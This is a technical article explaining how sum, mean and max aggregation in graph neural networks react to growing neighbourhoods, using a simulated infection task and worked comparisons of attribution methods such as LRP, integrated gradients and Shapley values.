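# How max and sum aggregation in graph neural networks respond to neighbourhood size, and what explanations reveal

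## How a graph neural network combines messages from neighbours

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by contacts. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's element or whether a person is sick. Edges can have features too. The network uses the graph and its features to compute an output for every node, such as whether a person will fall ill, or a single output for the whole graph, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water.

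A graph neural network computes in layers. In each layer, every node receives one vector from each of its neighbours (the nodes it shares an edge with), and a fixed function merges those vectors into one. Some nodes have two neighbours and others two thousand, so the function must accept any number of vectors. Common choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. They respond very differently as a neighbourhood grows, which affects both the network's predictions and the explanations researchers extract from it.

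### One layer, from the inside out

The usual name for this scheme is message passing. It comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight published models fitted a single template. Their template always adds the vectors up. A more general version, which leaves the merging function open, appears in a survey by Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*:

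h′ᵥ = Update( hᵥ , Aggregate{ Message(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ) : u ∈ N(v) } )

Here v is the receiving node, hᵥ is its current vector (in the first layer, usually its features), N(v) is the set of its neighbours, and eᵤᵥ holds the features of the edge between v and a neighbour u. The innermost function, the message function, is applied first. It is often a small neural network, and it turns each neighbour's vector into a message. It may also use the edge features and the receiving node's vector. The aggregator then combines all incoming messages into one vector. Finally, the update function combines that vector with hᵥ to produce h′ᵥ, the node's vector for the next layer. All nodes in a layer share the same learned functions. After L layers, a node's vector depends on nodes up to L edges away.

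How a message is built affects what information survives aggregation. Gilmer and colleagues point to an early model of molecules in which each message was the neighbour's vector and the edge's vector placed side by side. Adding such messages gives one total for the neighbours and a separate total for the edges. If a carbon atom has a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen, swapping the two bonds leaves both totals unchanged. The sum therefore doesn't record which bond leads to which atom, and no later step in that layer can recover the pairing.

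*Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Karaletsos, 2021) requires an aggregator's output to be in the same space as the individual messages and to be independent of their order, because the nodes of a graph have no natural order. The input to the aggregator is therefore a multiset, a collection in which the same element may occur more than once. Repeats are common in practice because two neighbours with equal features often send equal messages.

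Sum, mean and max all meet both requirements, and all three work separately on each channel (coordinate) of the message vectors. Suppose one neighbour sends (1, 0.2) and another sends (0.5, 0.9). The sum is (1.5, 1.1), the mean is (0.75, 0.55) and the max is (1, 0.9). Neither neighbour sent (1, 0.9), because its first value comes from the first neighbour and its second value from the second. With 64 channels, a subset of at most 64 neighbours, called a critical set, is enough to determine the whole output of max aggregation, however many neighbours the node has.

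*Convergence of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks with Generic Aggregation* (2023) describes max aggregation as often mentioned but less common in practice. The paper also treats max as a kind of mean, which makes sense for positive messages because their maximum is the limit of a power mean. A power mean raises each message to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. For the messages 1 and 0.5, this gives 0.75 at p = 1, about 0.79 at p = 2, and about 0.93 at p = 10. As p grows without limit, the result approaches 1, the maximum.

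If the task calls for one output for the whole graph, the network also needs a readout, a function that combines the vectors of all the nodes after the last layer. Like the aggregation over neighbours, the readout must accept any number of inputs in any order, and it is often a sum or a mean. But it is chosen separately, and its number of inputs depends on the size of the graph rather than the size of a neighbourhood. In a chain of a thousand nodes, a sum over neighbours never has more than two terms, because no node has more than two neighbours, while a sum readout has a thousand. A network can take the max over neighbours and the sum over nodes. Designers also choose different readouts for different data. In its graph classification tests, *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used a sum readout for molecules and proteins and a mean readout for social networks.

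### Why an image does not raise the problem

Neural networks for images also combine information from neighbourhoods. A three-by-three filter, however, always covers nine pixels, and each position has its own weight. Designers know in advance how many numbers the filter will add up, so they can scale the starting weights accordingly. Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues (2024) observe in *GNN-VPA* that this is not straightforward for graphs, because the number of terms varies from node to node.

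Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used the same contrast to explain why a network with sum aggregation gave a wrong answer about a simulated infection and one with max aggregation got it right. They argued that even small contributions can add up over a very large neighbourhood, whereas max pooling "is invariant w.r.t. the number of edges".

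That phrase is ambiguous. Adding an edge always adds a message, and whether the output changes depends on that message. There are at least four cases to distinguish, and the output of max aggregation does not stay the same in every case.

### Four ways a neighbourhood can grow

If a node receives the messages 1 and 0.5 in a single channel, their sum is 1.5, their mean is 0.75 and their max is 1.

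Suppose first that eight more neighbours appear and each sends a zero. The sum is still 1.5 and the max is still 1, but the mean drops to 0.15 because the same total is now divided by ten. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of growth zero-padding. The paper studies networks that take sets of any size, apply one function to each element, aggregate the results, and apply a second function to the aggregate. A graph layer does almost the same thing within one neighbourhood. The paper examines when a small input and its enlarged counterpart must give the same output.

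Their answer for zeros depends on two conditions, which also apply to graphs. A neighbour whose features are all zero may still send a nonzero message, since the message function may add a constant. Adding such neighbours therefore leaves a sum unchanged only if the function maps zero to zero. Even a message of zero can change the max if all the original messages are negative. If they are −1 and −0.5, for example, an added zero raises the max from −0.5 to 0. For this reason Levin and colleagues class max as incompatible with zero-padding in general. The problem does not arise if messages cannot be negative. In the infection network, the message function ends in a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an added zero cannot raise the max.

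If the neighbourhood instead grows by repeating the original pair until there are ten messages, five of 1 and five of 0.5, the max is still 1 and the mean is still 0.75, but the sum grows fivefold to 7.5. More generally, Xu and colleagues state that the mean depends only on the proportions of the elements in a multiset, and the max only on which distinct elements occur. Max therefore gives the same result for two identical neighbours as for three, which is a drawback wherever the answer is a count.

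No rescaled sum stays the same both when zeros are added and when every message is copied. A rescaled sum is cₙ times the total, where cₙ depends only on the number of messages n. Adding zeros doesn't change the total, so cₙ must be the same for every n. Making k copies of every message multiplies the total by k, so cₙ must be proportional to 1/n, which gives the mean. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) encounters this conflict in the readout of networks that process other neural networks as graphs, where a layer can be widened in either way. It uses the mean, so added zeros change the result. Max is not a rescaled sum, and it stays the same in both cases, at least when messages are never negative.

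The third case, which is closest to the infection example, adds 100 neighbours to the original pair, each sending a weak message of 0.02. The max does not change. The sum rises from 1.5 to 3.5, and more than half of the new total comes from the weak messages. Fifty of them together match the strongest neighbour. The mean falls to about 0.034, not far above the weak messages themselves. From this channel alone, the update function cannot distinguish a sum of 3.5 that comes from a few strong messages from one that comes mostly from weak ones. Other channels may help. For instance, if every neighbour sends a 1 in some channel, the sum there is the number of neighbours, and a network could in principle learn to correct for it.

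So far the largest message has stayed the same by construction. In real graphs a new neighbour brings its own features, and they may well exceed everything that came before. The simplest model of this is to draw every message afresh, independently, from one distribution. With a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) the expected value of the largest of n draws is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

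where φ is the density of the distribution and Φ its cumulative probability; *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives code for evaluating twice this quantity. For ten draws a table from the University of Washington lists 1.53875. For 100 draws the integral comes to about 2.51 and for 1,000 to about 3.24. The max creeps up, then, though slowly. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, covers samples of up to 100 million, and even at that size it puts the expected maximum at only about 5.7.

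The sum and the mean of such draws both have an expected value of zero, but their spreads differ. Schneckenreiter and colleagues note that the variance of the sum is n and that of the mean is 1/n, so the standard deviations are √n and 1/√n. They propose dividing the sum by √n, which keeps the variance at 1. Of the cases in this section, this works only for the one they designed it for. The original pair gives 1.06, but the result falls to 0.47 after adding eight zeros and rises to 2.37 after copying. They also concede that full independence is too strong an assumption, since all the messages to a node may depend on that node's own vector.

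| Messages in one channel | Number | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The same pair and eight zeros | 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Five copies of the pair | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The same pair and 100 messages of 0.02 | 102 | 3.5 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Fresh standard normal draws | 10 | 0 ± 3.2 | 0 ± 0.32 | 1.54 |
| Fresh standard normal draws | 100 | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 0.10 | 2.51 |
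| Fresh standard normal draws | 1,000 | 0 ± 32 | 0 ± 0.03 | 3.24 |

For the fresh draws, the table gives expected values, with one standard deviation after the ± sign for the sum and the mean.

Levin and colleagues ran the last case through untrained networks with random weights. As the sets of normal draws grew, the outputs of the sum and max networks drifted, while the output of the mean network settled at a limit, with an error that shrank roughly as 1/√n. The result for max depends on the distribution, since normal draws have no upper bound. If messages cannot exceed some ceiling, the max levels off. For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected value is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten neighbours and 0.99 for a hundred.

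Adding repeated neighbours or neighbours with smaller messages leaves the max unchanged, but a single new neighbour with a larger message changes it. If one of a thousand zero messages changes to 1, the average rises by 0.001 and the max by 1. Adding one message changes the sum unless that message is exactly zero, though several added messages can cancel out if some are negative. Max aggregation is therefore invariant to the number of neighbours as long as no added message exceeds the current maximum, which depends on the data and the learned message function.

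The aggregator also affects explanations of a network's predictions. An attribution is a score for each input (a node, an edge or a single feature) that measures how much the input accounts for one prediction. For example, Baldassarre and Azizpour computed each atom's positive or negative contribution to the predicted solubility of a sugar molecule.

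## An immune node surrounded by sick neighbours

Baldassarre and Azizpour designed their infection task to test explanations. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the rule and can check an explanation against it, whereas the true reason for an answer may be unknown with real data. Each graph represents a group of people, some sick and some immune. Directed edges represent their relationships, and an edge may be virtual, like a friendship that exists only online. A sick person infects everyone at the other end of their non-virtual edges, except those who are immune. The network receives the starting state and must predict who will be sick after one step.

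In one example graph, nodes 1 and 2 are among those that start out sick. Node 2 has a non-virtual edge to node 10, which falls ill, and a virtual edge to node 13, which doesn't. Node 4 is a neighbour of node 1 but stays healthy because it is immune. A network with max aggregation predicted the state of every node in this graph correctly.

Two of each node's four features record whether the person is sick and whether they are immune, and the other two are random numbers. One of each edge's two features records whether the edge is virtual, and the other is random. The network should learn to ignore the random features, and a good explanation should assign them no importance. Baldassarre and Azizpour coded yes and no as +1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0 because of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the attribution methods they tested. LRP divides a layer's output among its inputs according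 to what each contributed, and an input of zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum. If 0 meant "healthy", a person's good health could never count as a reason for the prediction that they stay well.

PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, includes a dataset with the same name as this task, *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset*. It cites the same paper, but its task is to predict the length of the shortest path to an infected node.

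The network has a single layer of message passing, which is enough because the infection travels only one edge. Each message depends only on the features of the sender and the edge, and the network aggregates messages by sum or max. It outputs a score for each node, and a positive score means "sick". The message and update functions are small neural networks with rectifiers. Training used L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

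Baldassarre and Azizpour generated 100,000 training graphs of at most 30 nodes with the Barabási–Albert algorithm. The algorithm adds nodes one at a time and tends to attach each new node to nodes that already have many neighbours, so a few nodes become hubs while most have only a few edges. In the training graphs, at most 10 percent of the nodes were sick and at most 30 percent were immune. The validation and test graphs had up to 60 nodes, with at most 40 percent sick and at most 60 percent immune.

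Baldassarre and Azizpour report that both aggregators did well overall, but that sum "fails in some corner cases". They illustrate one with a small graph in which node 2 is immune and surrounded by sick nodes. The max network correctly predicted that node 2 would stay healthy, and the sum network got it wrong. They give no error rate for either aggregator and don't say how many such cases they found, so the example shows that a trained sum network can fail in this way, but not how often.

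For the max network's correct answer, two of the paper's three attribution methods identified the right reason, node 2's immunity. These were LRP and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Guided backpropagation missed the immunity because it lowers the score, and the method discards negative effects on its way back through the network.

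### What the graphs left out

The way the graphs were generated makes the failure less surprising. The program attached each new node to two older ones. It then made the oldest nodes sick and the next oldest immune, and deleted 30 percent of the directed edges at random. An immune node's sick neighbours are therefore all older than the node itself, and it has at most two older neighbours, so no immune node in this data can have more than two sick neighbours.

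This limit doesn't depend on the size of the graph or the proportion of sick people, so it holds for both the 30-node and 60-node graphs. A network could get every node right in training, validation and testing and still be wrong about every immune person with three or more sick contacts. Both aggregators did well overall even though sum failed on the illustrated node, because that node lies outside the range that the overall results cover.

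### How the total outgrows the penalty

A made-up network with round numbers makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that each sick contact sends a message of 1 through a non-virtual edge, and that the score of a node that starts out healthy is

score = (aggregated messages) − 10 × (1 if immune, otherwise 0) − 0.5.

For people who aren't immune, both aggregators give the right answer. With no sick contacts the score is −0.5, and with one it is 0.5. More contacts raise the score under sum and leave it at 0.5 under max, but either way it stays positive. For an immune person the two come apart:

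| Sick contacts of an immune node | Score with sum | Score with max |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| 2 | −8.5 | −9.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −9.5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| 25 | 14.5 | −9.5 |

The sum network classifies the immune node correctly with up to 10 sick neighbours and incorrectly with 11 or more. If the usual logistic function converts scores to probabilities, the network gives the node a 62 percent probability of infection with 11 sick neighbours and more than 99.999 percent with 25. The max network returns a score of −9.5 whether one neighbour is sick or a thousand are.

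The penalty of 10 is arbitrary, and a trained network may well learn a smaller one. If immune nodes never have more than two sick neighbours in training, a penalty of 2 is enough to get every answer right. A larger penalty still reduces the training loss by making correct predictions more confident, but the gains shrink quickly. For an immune node with two sick contacts, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by only about 0.03, while L1 regularisation adds the same amount to the loss for every unit of weight. A network with a penalty of 5 would give the wrong answer for an immune node with six sick contacts.

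In the table, each sick contact sends a full-sized message, the same one that correctly marks a person without immunity as infected. It is small only compared with the penalty for being immune. This doesn't quite match Baldassarre and Azizpour's explanation that small contributions add up over a large neighbourhood. Their explanation better fits a different failure, in which messages that should be zero are not.

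Suppose harmless neighbours, those who are healthy or have only a virtual connection, each contribute 0.02 instead of zero. Under sum, a healthy person with no immunity and no sick contacts then has a score of 0.02k − 0.5, where k is the number of harmless neighbours. The score is zero at 25 neighbours and positive at 26, so the network predicts an infection that has no source. Under max, the score is −0.48 for any k above zero.

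Leaks of this size could come from the random features. Suppose the network has kept a weight of 0.08 on a feature distributed uniformly between −1 and +1, and everything else in a harmless neighbour's message cancels out. The rectifier sets negative messages to zero, so errors can't cancel across neighbours, and the mean message is 0.02. Max is safe here because no message can exceed 0.08.

The training graphs lack immune nodes with crowds of sick neighbours, but they do include healthy hubs with many harmless neighbours, so training works against leaks to some extent. But a leak of 0.02 per neighbour adds only 0.2 for a hub with ten harmless neighbours, too little to change the answer. The same leak becomes a problem in a larger graph, so this is a case of size shift, unlike the immune node.

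Max can also produce false alarms. If one harmless neighbour in a hundred sent a message above 0.5, a healthy person with 100 such neighbours would have a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one, which is enough to cause a false alarm. With the same weights, every false alarm under max also occurs under sum, because a total of non-negative messages is never smaller than the largest of them.

Max aggregation also fits the infection rule, which depends on whether a node has at least one sick contact, not on how many it has. If sick contacts are marked 1 and all others 0, the max is 1 exactly when at least one contact is sick.

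### What sum can represent and what it learns

None of this means that a network with sum aggregation is unable to follow the rule. There are at least two ways to do it exactly. Write T for the total of the incoming messages, and assume for the moment that harmless neighbours send exact zeros. The update function can cap the total at 1 with two rectifiers:

min(T, 1) = max(0, T) − max(0, T − 1).

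With the cap, an immune person's score is 1 − 10 − 0.5 = −9.5 for any number of sick contacts, just as with max. The infection network was large enough to implement the cap, which uses one of its eight message channels and two of the update function's eight rectified units. The node's own sickness and immunity take two more of those units.

The second way is to keep the messages from arriving at all. With each feature written as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, which a rectifier can produce from the +1 and −1 code, the message could be

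max(0, sick sender − virtual edge − immune receiver).

This equals 1 if a sick person has a non-virtual edge to someone without immunity, and exactly 0 otherwise. An immune node's total is therefore zero however many sick neighbours it has, and harmless neighbours add nothing to any node's total. A score of T − 0.5 is then correct for every node that starts out healthy.

The cap protects immune people from large totals but doesn't stop leaks from adding up, since 26 leaks of 0.02 total 0.52, well below the cap. Exact zeros solve both problems. The infection network couldn't have used the full second formula, because its messages depended only on the sender and the edge, although the general design that Baldassarre and Azizpour describe also lets messages depend on the receiver's features. Without its last term, the formula still gives exact zeros for harmless neighbours, and the cap can then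 handle immunity.

The network could have represented the rule, so the fault lies in the weights it learned. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) studied a similar gap between what sum networks can represent and what they learn in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*. They chose tasks where the best available solution ignores the edges. Each layer of their networks multiplies a node's own vector by one set of weights and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, so setting the second set to zero would make the network ignore the edges.

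In a synthetic version of the problem, a graph's label depended only on the sum of its nodes' features, and the edges were random. A network trained on these graphs reached 94.5 percent accuracy. When trained on the same nodes with all edges removed, the same network reached 97.5 percent. The network trained with edges could also have represented the better solution, but it didn't learn it.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues explain the result with the simplest possible case, a single layer without rectifiers whose outputs are added up over the whole graph. A node's features xᵢ enter the total once through the node itself and once through each of its dᵢ neighbours, so the output is

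w₁ · Σ xᵢ + w₂ · Σ dᵢxᵢ,

where w₁ holds the weights for a node's own features and w₂ those for its neighbours' features. The ideal solution has w₂ = 0. But if every node in the training data has the same number of neighbours r, the output simplifies to (w₁ + r w₂) · Σ xᵢ, and the data no longer determine how to divide the work between w₁ and w₂. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, settles the matter by favouring small weights. When a network of this kind fits the training data perfectly, it converges to w₂ = r w₁. With five neighbours per node, the weights that ought to be zero end up five times as large as the others.

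This does no harm on the training graphs. A node with d neighbours counts in proportion to 1 + 5d, and every training node has five neighbours, so they all count as 26. In a star with 20 leaves, however, the centre counts as 101 and each leaf as 6, so the centre affects the label almost 17 times as much as a leaf, when the two should count equally. Measured accuracy follows this pattern. The trained network kept 100 percent accuracy when every node had 10 or 15 neighbours, but its accuracy fell to 98.0 and 93.2 percent on two kinds of Barabási–Albert graph and to 75.9 percent on star graphs.

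More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of training and test distributions, the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time even after infinitely many training examples. Their proof doesn't directly cover the immune node, because it applies to linear networks and to labels that don't depend on the edges, whereas the infection network has rectifiers and needs the edges. But in both cases several solutions fit the training graphs equally well, and the preference for small weights, which L1 regularisation strengthens, doesn't depend on how a solution behaves in neighbourhoods that the training graphs lack. This is the most plausible account of why the sum network failed, though confirming it would require examining the learned weights, which Baldassarre and Azizpour don't analyse.

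### Remedies

Training on a wider range of neighbourhoods is the obvious remedy, but it would only rule out some bad solutions, not guarantee the good one. For the immune node, larger graphs from the same generator would not have been enough, because its limit of two sick neighbours applies at every graph size. The generator would have to assign sickness at random or place immune nodes among sick ones. If training included immune people with up to 25 sick contacts, a penalty of 10 would produce visible errors. The model could correct them by learning the cap, which works for any number of sick contacts, or by raising the penalty to 25, which fails once there are 26.

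Bechler-Speicher and colleagues instead made the neighbourhoods more alike. They reduced the relative spread in the number of neighbours by adding edges between nodes with few neighbours, and marked the new edges with a feature so that the network could distinguish them from the original ones. Accuracy improved for all four kinds of network they tried, on all 11 datasets. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, the accuracy of a network with sum aggregation rose from 76.5 to 80.1 percent. Adding edges would probably not help with infections, because an immune hub would still have all its sick contacts, and each new edge would bring another neighbour that could leak.

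They also suggest penalising the weights on neighbours if the graph is known to matter little. In the made-up network, if the message from a sick contact shrank from 1 to 0.6, the network would fail at 18 sick contacts instead of 11. The message couldn't shrink below 0.5, because one sick contact has to be enough to infect someone who isn't immune.

Changing the architecture is more reliable when the designer knows something about the rule. A saturating update, which levels off as the total grows, builds in the cap instead of leaving it to training. The network can then no longer distinguish large totals, which is harmless for predicting infections but not for tasks that depend on a count. Gated messages, which multiply each message by a factor computed from the sender, the edge and the receiver, can block messages to immune nodes. A gate that ends in a rectifier can close fully, but a smooth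 gate might still let through 1 percent of each message. Without any further penalty for immunity, the network would then predict that an immune person with 51 sick contacts becomes infected.

The mean is also bounded, so an immune node's average message can't exceed 1. But the mean can cause the opposite error, where the network misses a real infection. For example, one sick contact among three neighbours gives an average of 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. Degree scalers, which multiply the aggregated messages by a function of the number of neighbours, are more flexible, and researchers have tried them on ordinary node-classification data.

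For this rule, the simplest remedy is to use max, which handles the immune node without a cap or a gate. The drawback is that its explanations can be incomplete. If a healthy person has two sick contacts, either of whom would have been enough to infect them, the max network correctly predicts the infection, but only one of the contacts receives any attribution.

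## A healthy node with two sick neighbours

Baldassarre and Azizpour trained one network with max aggregation and one with sum, and tested both on a small graph in which a healthy node has two sick neighbours. They applied three attribution methods (sensitivity analysis, guided backpropagation and LRP) to each network's prediction for the healthy node. All three methods identified both sick neighbours as sources of the infection for the sum network, but only one of them for the max network.

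They illustrate this with a single graph and don't count how often it happens. One graph is still fairly convincing, because the result follows largely from how a maximum is computed. All three methods pass some quantity backwards from the output, through the aggregator, to the inputs.

### Three ways to trace a prediction back

Sensitivity analysis attributes to each input x the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input, (∂f/∂x)². After the network computes its prediction, the software works backwards through the layers, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule, until it reaches the node and edge features. Baldassarre and Azizpour left out the squaring in their more detailed illustrations because the derivative's sign shows whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

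Guided backpropagation follows the same route, but it discards negative effects by replacing negative values with zero wherever the backward pass crosses a rectifier.

LRP passes back the output value itself instead of a derivative. It calls this quantity relevance. Suppose unit j in one layer receives inputs xᵢ from the layer below, with weights wᵢⱼ and a bias bⱼ (a constant that the unit adds). The contribution of input i is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. In its usual form, the epsilon rule gives input i the relevance

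Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ + ε) ] Rⱼ,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Baldassarre and Azizpour set it to 10⁻¹⁶. If a unit has contributions of 3 and −1, no bias and a relevance of 2, its inputs receive 3 and −1, which add up to 2 again. With a bias of 2, the unit's output would be 4. If its relevance were also 4, the inputs would still receive 3 and −1, and the remaining 2 would go to the bias, where it explains nothing about the graph.

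Unlike this rule, the one printed in their paper keeps only the positive part of each contribution. In the example without a bias, the first input would then receive the whole 2. Every share would be positive or zero, so all the relevance from one prediction would have the same sign as the output. Their illustrations show positive and negative relevance side by side, so their code presumably uses the full contributions.

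The methods can explain the same prediction quite differently. In a graph where node 2 catches the disease from node 1, sensitivity analysis gave node 2 a high score because the output would rise if node 2 had been "more sick" at the start. Guided backpropagation identified node 1 but gave little importance to the edge between them. LRP gave positive relevance to node 1's sickness and to the fact that the edge isn't virtual, and negative relevance to node 2's initial good health. Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP closest to how a person would describe cause and effect. But even LRP ignored node 4, which they attribute to max pooling.

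### Crossing the aggregator

Suppose a node with one channel receives the messages 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 from its three neighbours, and we treat these messages as the inputs. The first two could come from sick contacts and the third from a harmless one. The sum is 2.0 and the max is 1.0.

The derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation pass the same value back to all three neighbours, and the attributions at this point are (1, 1, 1). Both methods give credit to the two sick neighbours, but can't distinguish them from the harmless one until the backward pass continues into the message function. LRP divides the total of 2.0 in proportion to the messages and gives (1.0, 0.9, 0.1).

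For the max, the derivative is 1 for the winning neighbour and 0 for the others. Raising the second message from 0.9 to 0.95 would not change the output, so its derivative is zero, like that of the third message. Everything further back along that route is also multiplied by zero. LRP has the same problem if it treats the max as a switch that lets one message through, because the winner then receives all the relevance. All three methods give (1, 0, 0), regardless of the size of the losing messages.

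Gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by its input, corrects the result for the sum but not for the max. The sum now gives (1.0, 0.9, 0.1), as with LRP, while the max still gives (1, 0, 0), because 0.9 is multiplied by a derivative of zero.

Integrated gradients is a more elaborate method that also takes account of derivatives away from the actual input. It starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the derivatives along the way:

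IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

With a baseline of zero, the messages at the halfway point are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The first message is the largest there and at every other point after the start, because scaling all the messages by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The derivatives of the max with respect to the second and third messages are therefore zero along the path, and the result is again (1, 0, 0). For the sum, the derivatives are always 1, which gives (1.0, 0.9, 0.1).

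This result depends on treating the messages as the inputs. If the path starts from the neighbours' features instead, which message is largest can change along it. Suppose each of the two sick neighbours has a single feature x = 1, the first sends the message max(0, 2x − 1), and the second sends 0.9x. The messages are still 1.0 and 0.9. But as x goes from 0 to 1, the second message is larger for the first 91 percent of the path, so the second neighbour receives an attribution of 0.82 and the first only 0.18. Integrated gradients can therefore assign attribution to a neighbour whose final message is not the maximum, but the amount depends more on the shape of the message function than on the neighbour's importance.

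Max aggregation can also spread attribution over several neighbours when there is more than one channel, because each channel can select a different neighbour. In a larger graph from the infection study, node 10 catches the disease from node 2. LRP on the max network gave positive relevance to node 2 and negative relevance to node 7, a healthy neighbour with a virtual connection. Node 7 probably had the largest message in a channel where healthy or virtual contacts send large messages. A second sick neighbour, however, would compete with the first in the same channels, and it receives no relevance if none of them select it.

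### Ties and small differences

Two sick contacts in the infection data may well send equal messages, because if both edges are non-virtual, the contacts differ only in their random features. A network that learned the rule perfectly would send the same message from both, and the attribution would depend on how the software handles ties.

At a tie, the maximum has no unique derivative. Any non-negative weights on the tied inputs that add up to 1 are mathematically acceptable, including (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The even split has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, *torch.amax* divides the gradient evenly between equal maxima, according to its documentation. PyTorch's `max` does the same when it takes the maximum over a whole array, but when it works along one dimension it sends the gradient only to the element whose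 index it returns. In an example from the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, two inputs both equal 1. PyTorch's maximum over the whole array gives them gradients of 0.5 and 0.5, while Python's built-in `max` gives 1 and 0.

According to a reply in another thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, PyTorch's developers keep the inconsistency because changing it could break existing programs. Max pooling for images sends the whole gradient to one element, according to the same thread.

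The software may also affect how tied neighbours share credit. On CPUs, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils._scatter* uses PyTorch's `scatter_reduce_` in `amax` mode. On GPUs, it normally uses the PyTorch Scatter package instead if that package is installed and the computation needs gradients. In an older version of the package, PyTorch Scatter's *Source code for torch_scatter.max* stores the index of one winner and sends the whole gradient there in the backward pass. If `scatter_reduce_` splits ties as `amax` does, two identical sick contacts would each receive half the credit on one machine, while one of them would receive all of it on another.

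Splitting the credit evenly between neighbours helps only when their messages tie exactly. With messages of 1.0 and 0.999, the first neighbour receives all the credit. In the infection network, a gap of this size could come from a small leftover weight on a random feature. That feature, which has nothing to do with the disease, would then determine which of the two sick contacts appears in the explanation.

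### Shapley values and the airport game

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To calculate them for the three neighbours, we add the neighbours one at a time, record how much each raises the output, and average over all possible orders. The output is zero when no neighbours are present.

The three neighbours can join in six orders. Under max aggregation, the first neighbour adds 1.0 in the two orders where it joins first, 0.9 in the one order where only the third neighbour is already present, and 0.1 in the three orders where it joins after the second. Its average contribution is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 6, or about 0.533.

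There is a shortcut for any number of neighbours, known from the "airport game". In this game, several airlines share the cost of a runway that must be long enough for the largest aircraft. All of them need the first stretch, so they share its cost equally. Each further stretch is shared only by the airlines whose aircraft need it. With the messages sorted from smallest to largest, m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₙ, and m₀ = 0, the Shapley value of the k-th smallest is

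φₖ = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁) / (n − j + 1).

In the example, all three neighbours share the first 0.1 and receive about 0.033 each. The two stronger ones share the next 0.8 and receive 0.4 each. The strongest neighbour alone receives the last 0.1. The Shapley values are therefore about (0.533, 0.433, 0.033), which add up to the maximum of 1.0. For the sum, a neighbour adds its own message regardless of when it joins, so the Shapley values are (1.0, 0.9, 0.1).

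| Attribution method | Through the sum | Through the max |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| LRP | (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.533, 0.433, 0.033) |

Shapley values differ from the other methods because they include cases where the winner is absent. In half of the orders, the second neighbour joins before the first and adds 0.8 or 0.9.

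A method can use Shapley values and still lose this advantage at the aggregator. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) introduces SHAPExplainer, an attribution method for networks that compare parts of a graph with learned patterns. These networks aggregate the similarity scores for each pattern and pass the results to a final predictor. SHAPExplainer computes Shapley values only for the predictor, then uses a separate rule to carry them back through the aggregator. Each part of the graph receives credit in proportion to its score if the aggregator is a sum, but the part with the highest score receives all the credit if it is a max.

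Here the max is taken over parts of a graph instead of a node's neighbours, but the arithmetic is the same. With scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a predictor that passes the max on unchanged, SHAPExplainer gives (1, 0, 0), whereas the exact Shapley values for the whole computation are (0.533, 0.433, 0.033). Proszewska and Siddharth justify their rule by saying that only the largest element contributes to the output. That is true when every element is present, but Shapley values also depend on what happens when some are missing.

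The shortcut did no visible harm in the paper's tests, which measured how well each explanation overlapped with the known correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network with max aggregation, SHAPExplainer scored 0.33 on a synthetic dataset and 0.64 on a set of molecules. A method that estimates Shapley values for the whole network by sampling scored 0.32 and 0.65. But each synthetic graph contains only one planted pattern, so the synthetic test can't show whether a method misses a second, equally good reason for a prediction.

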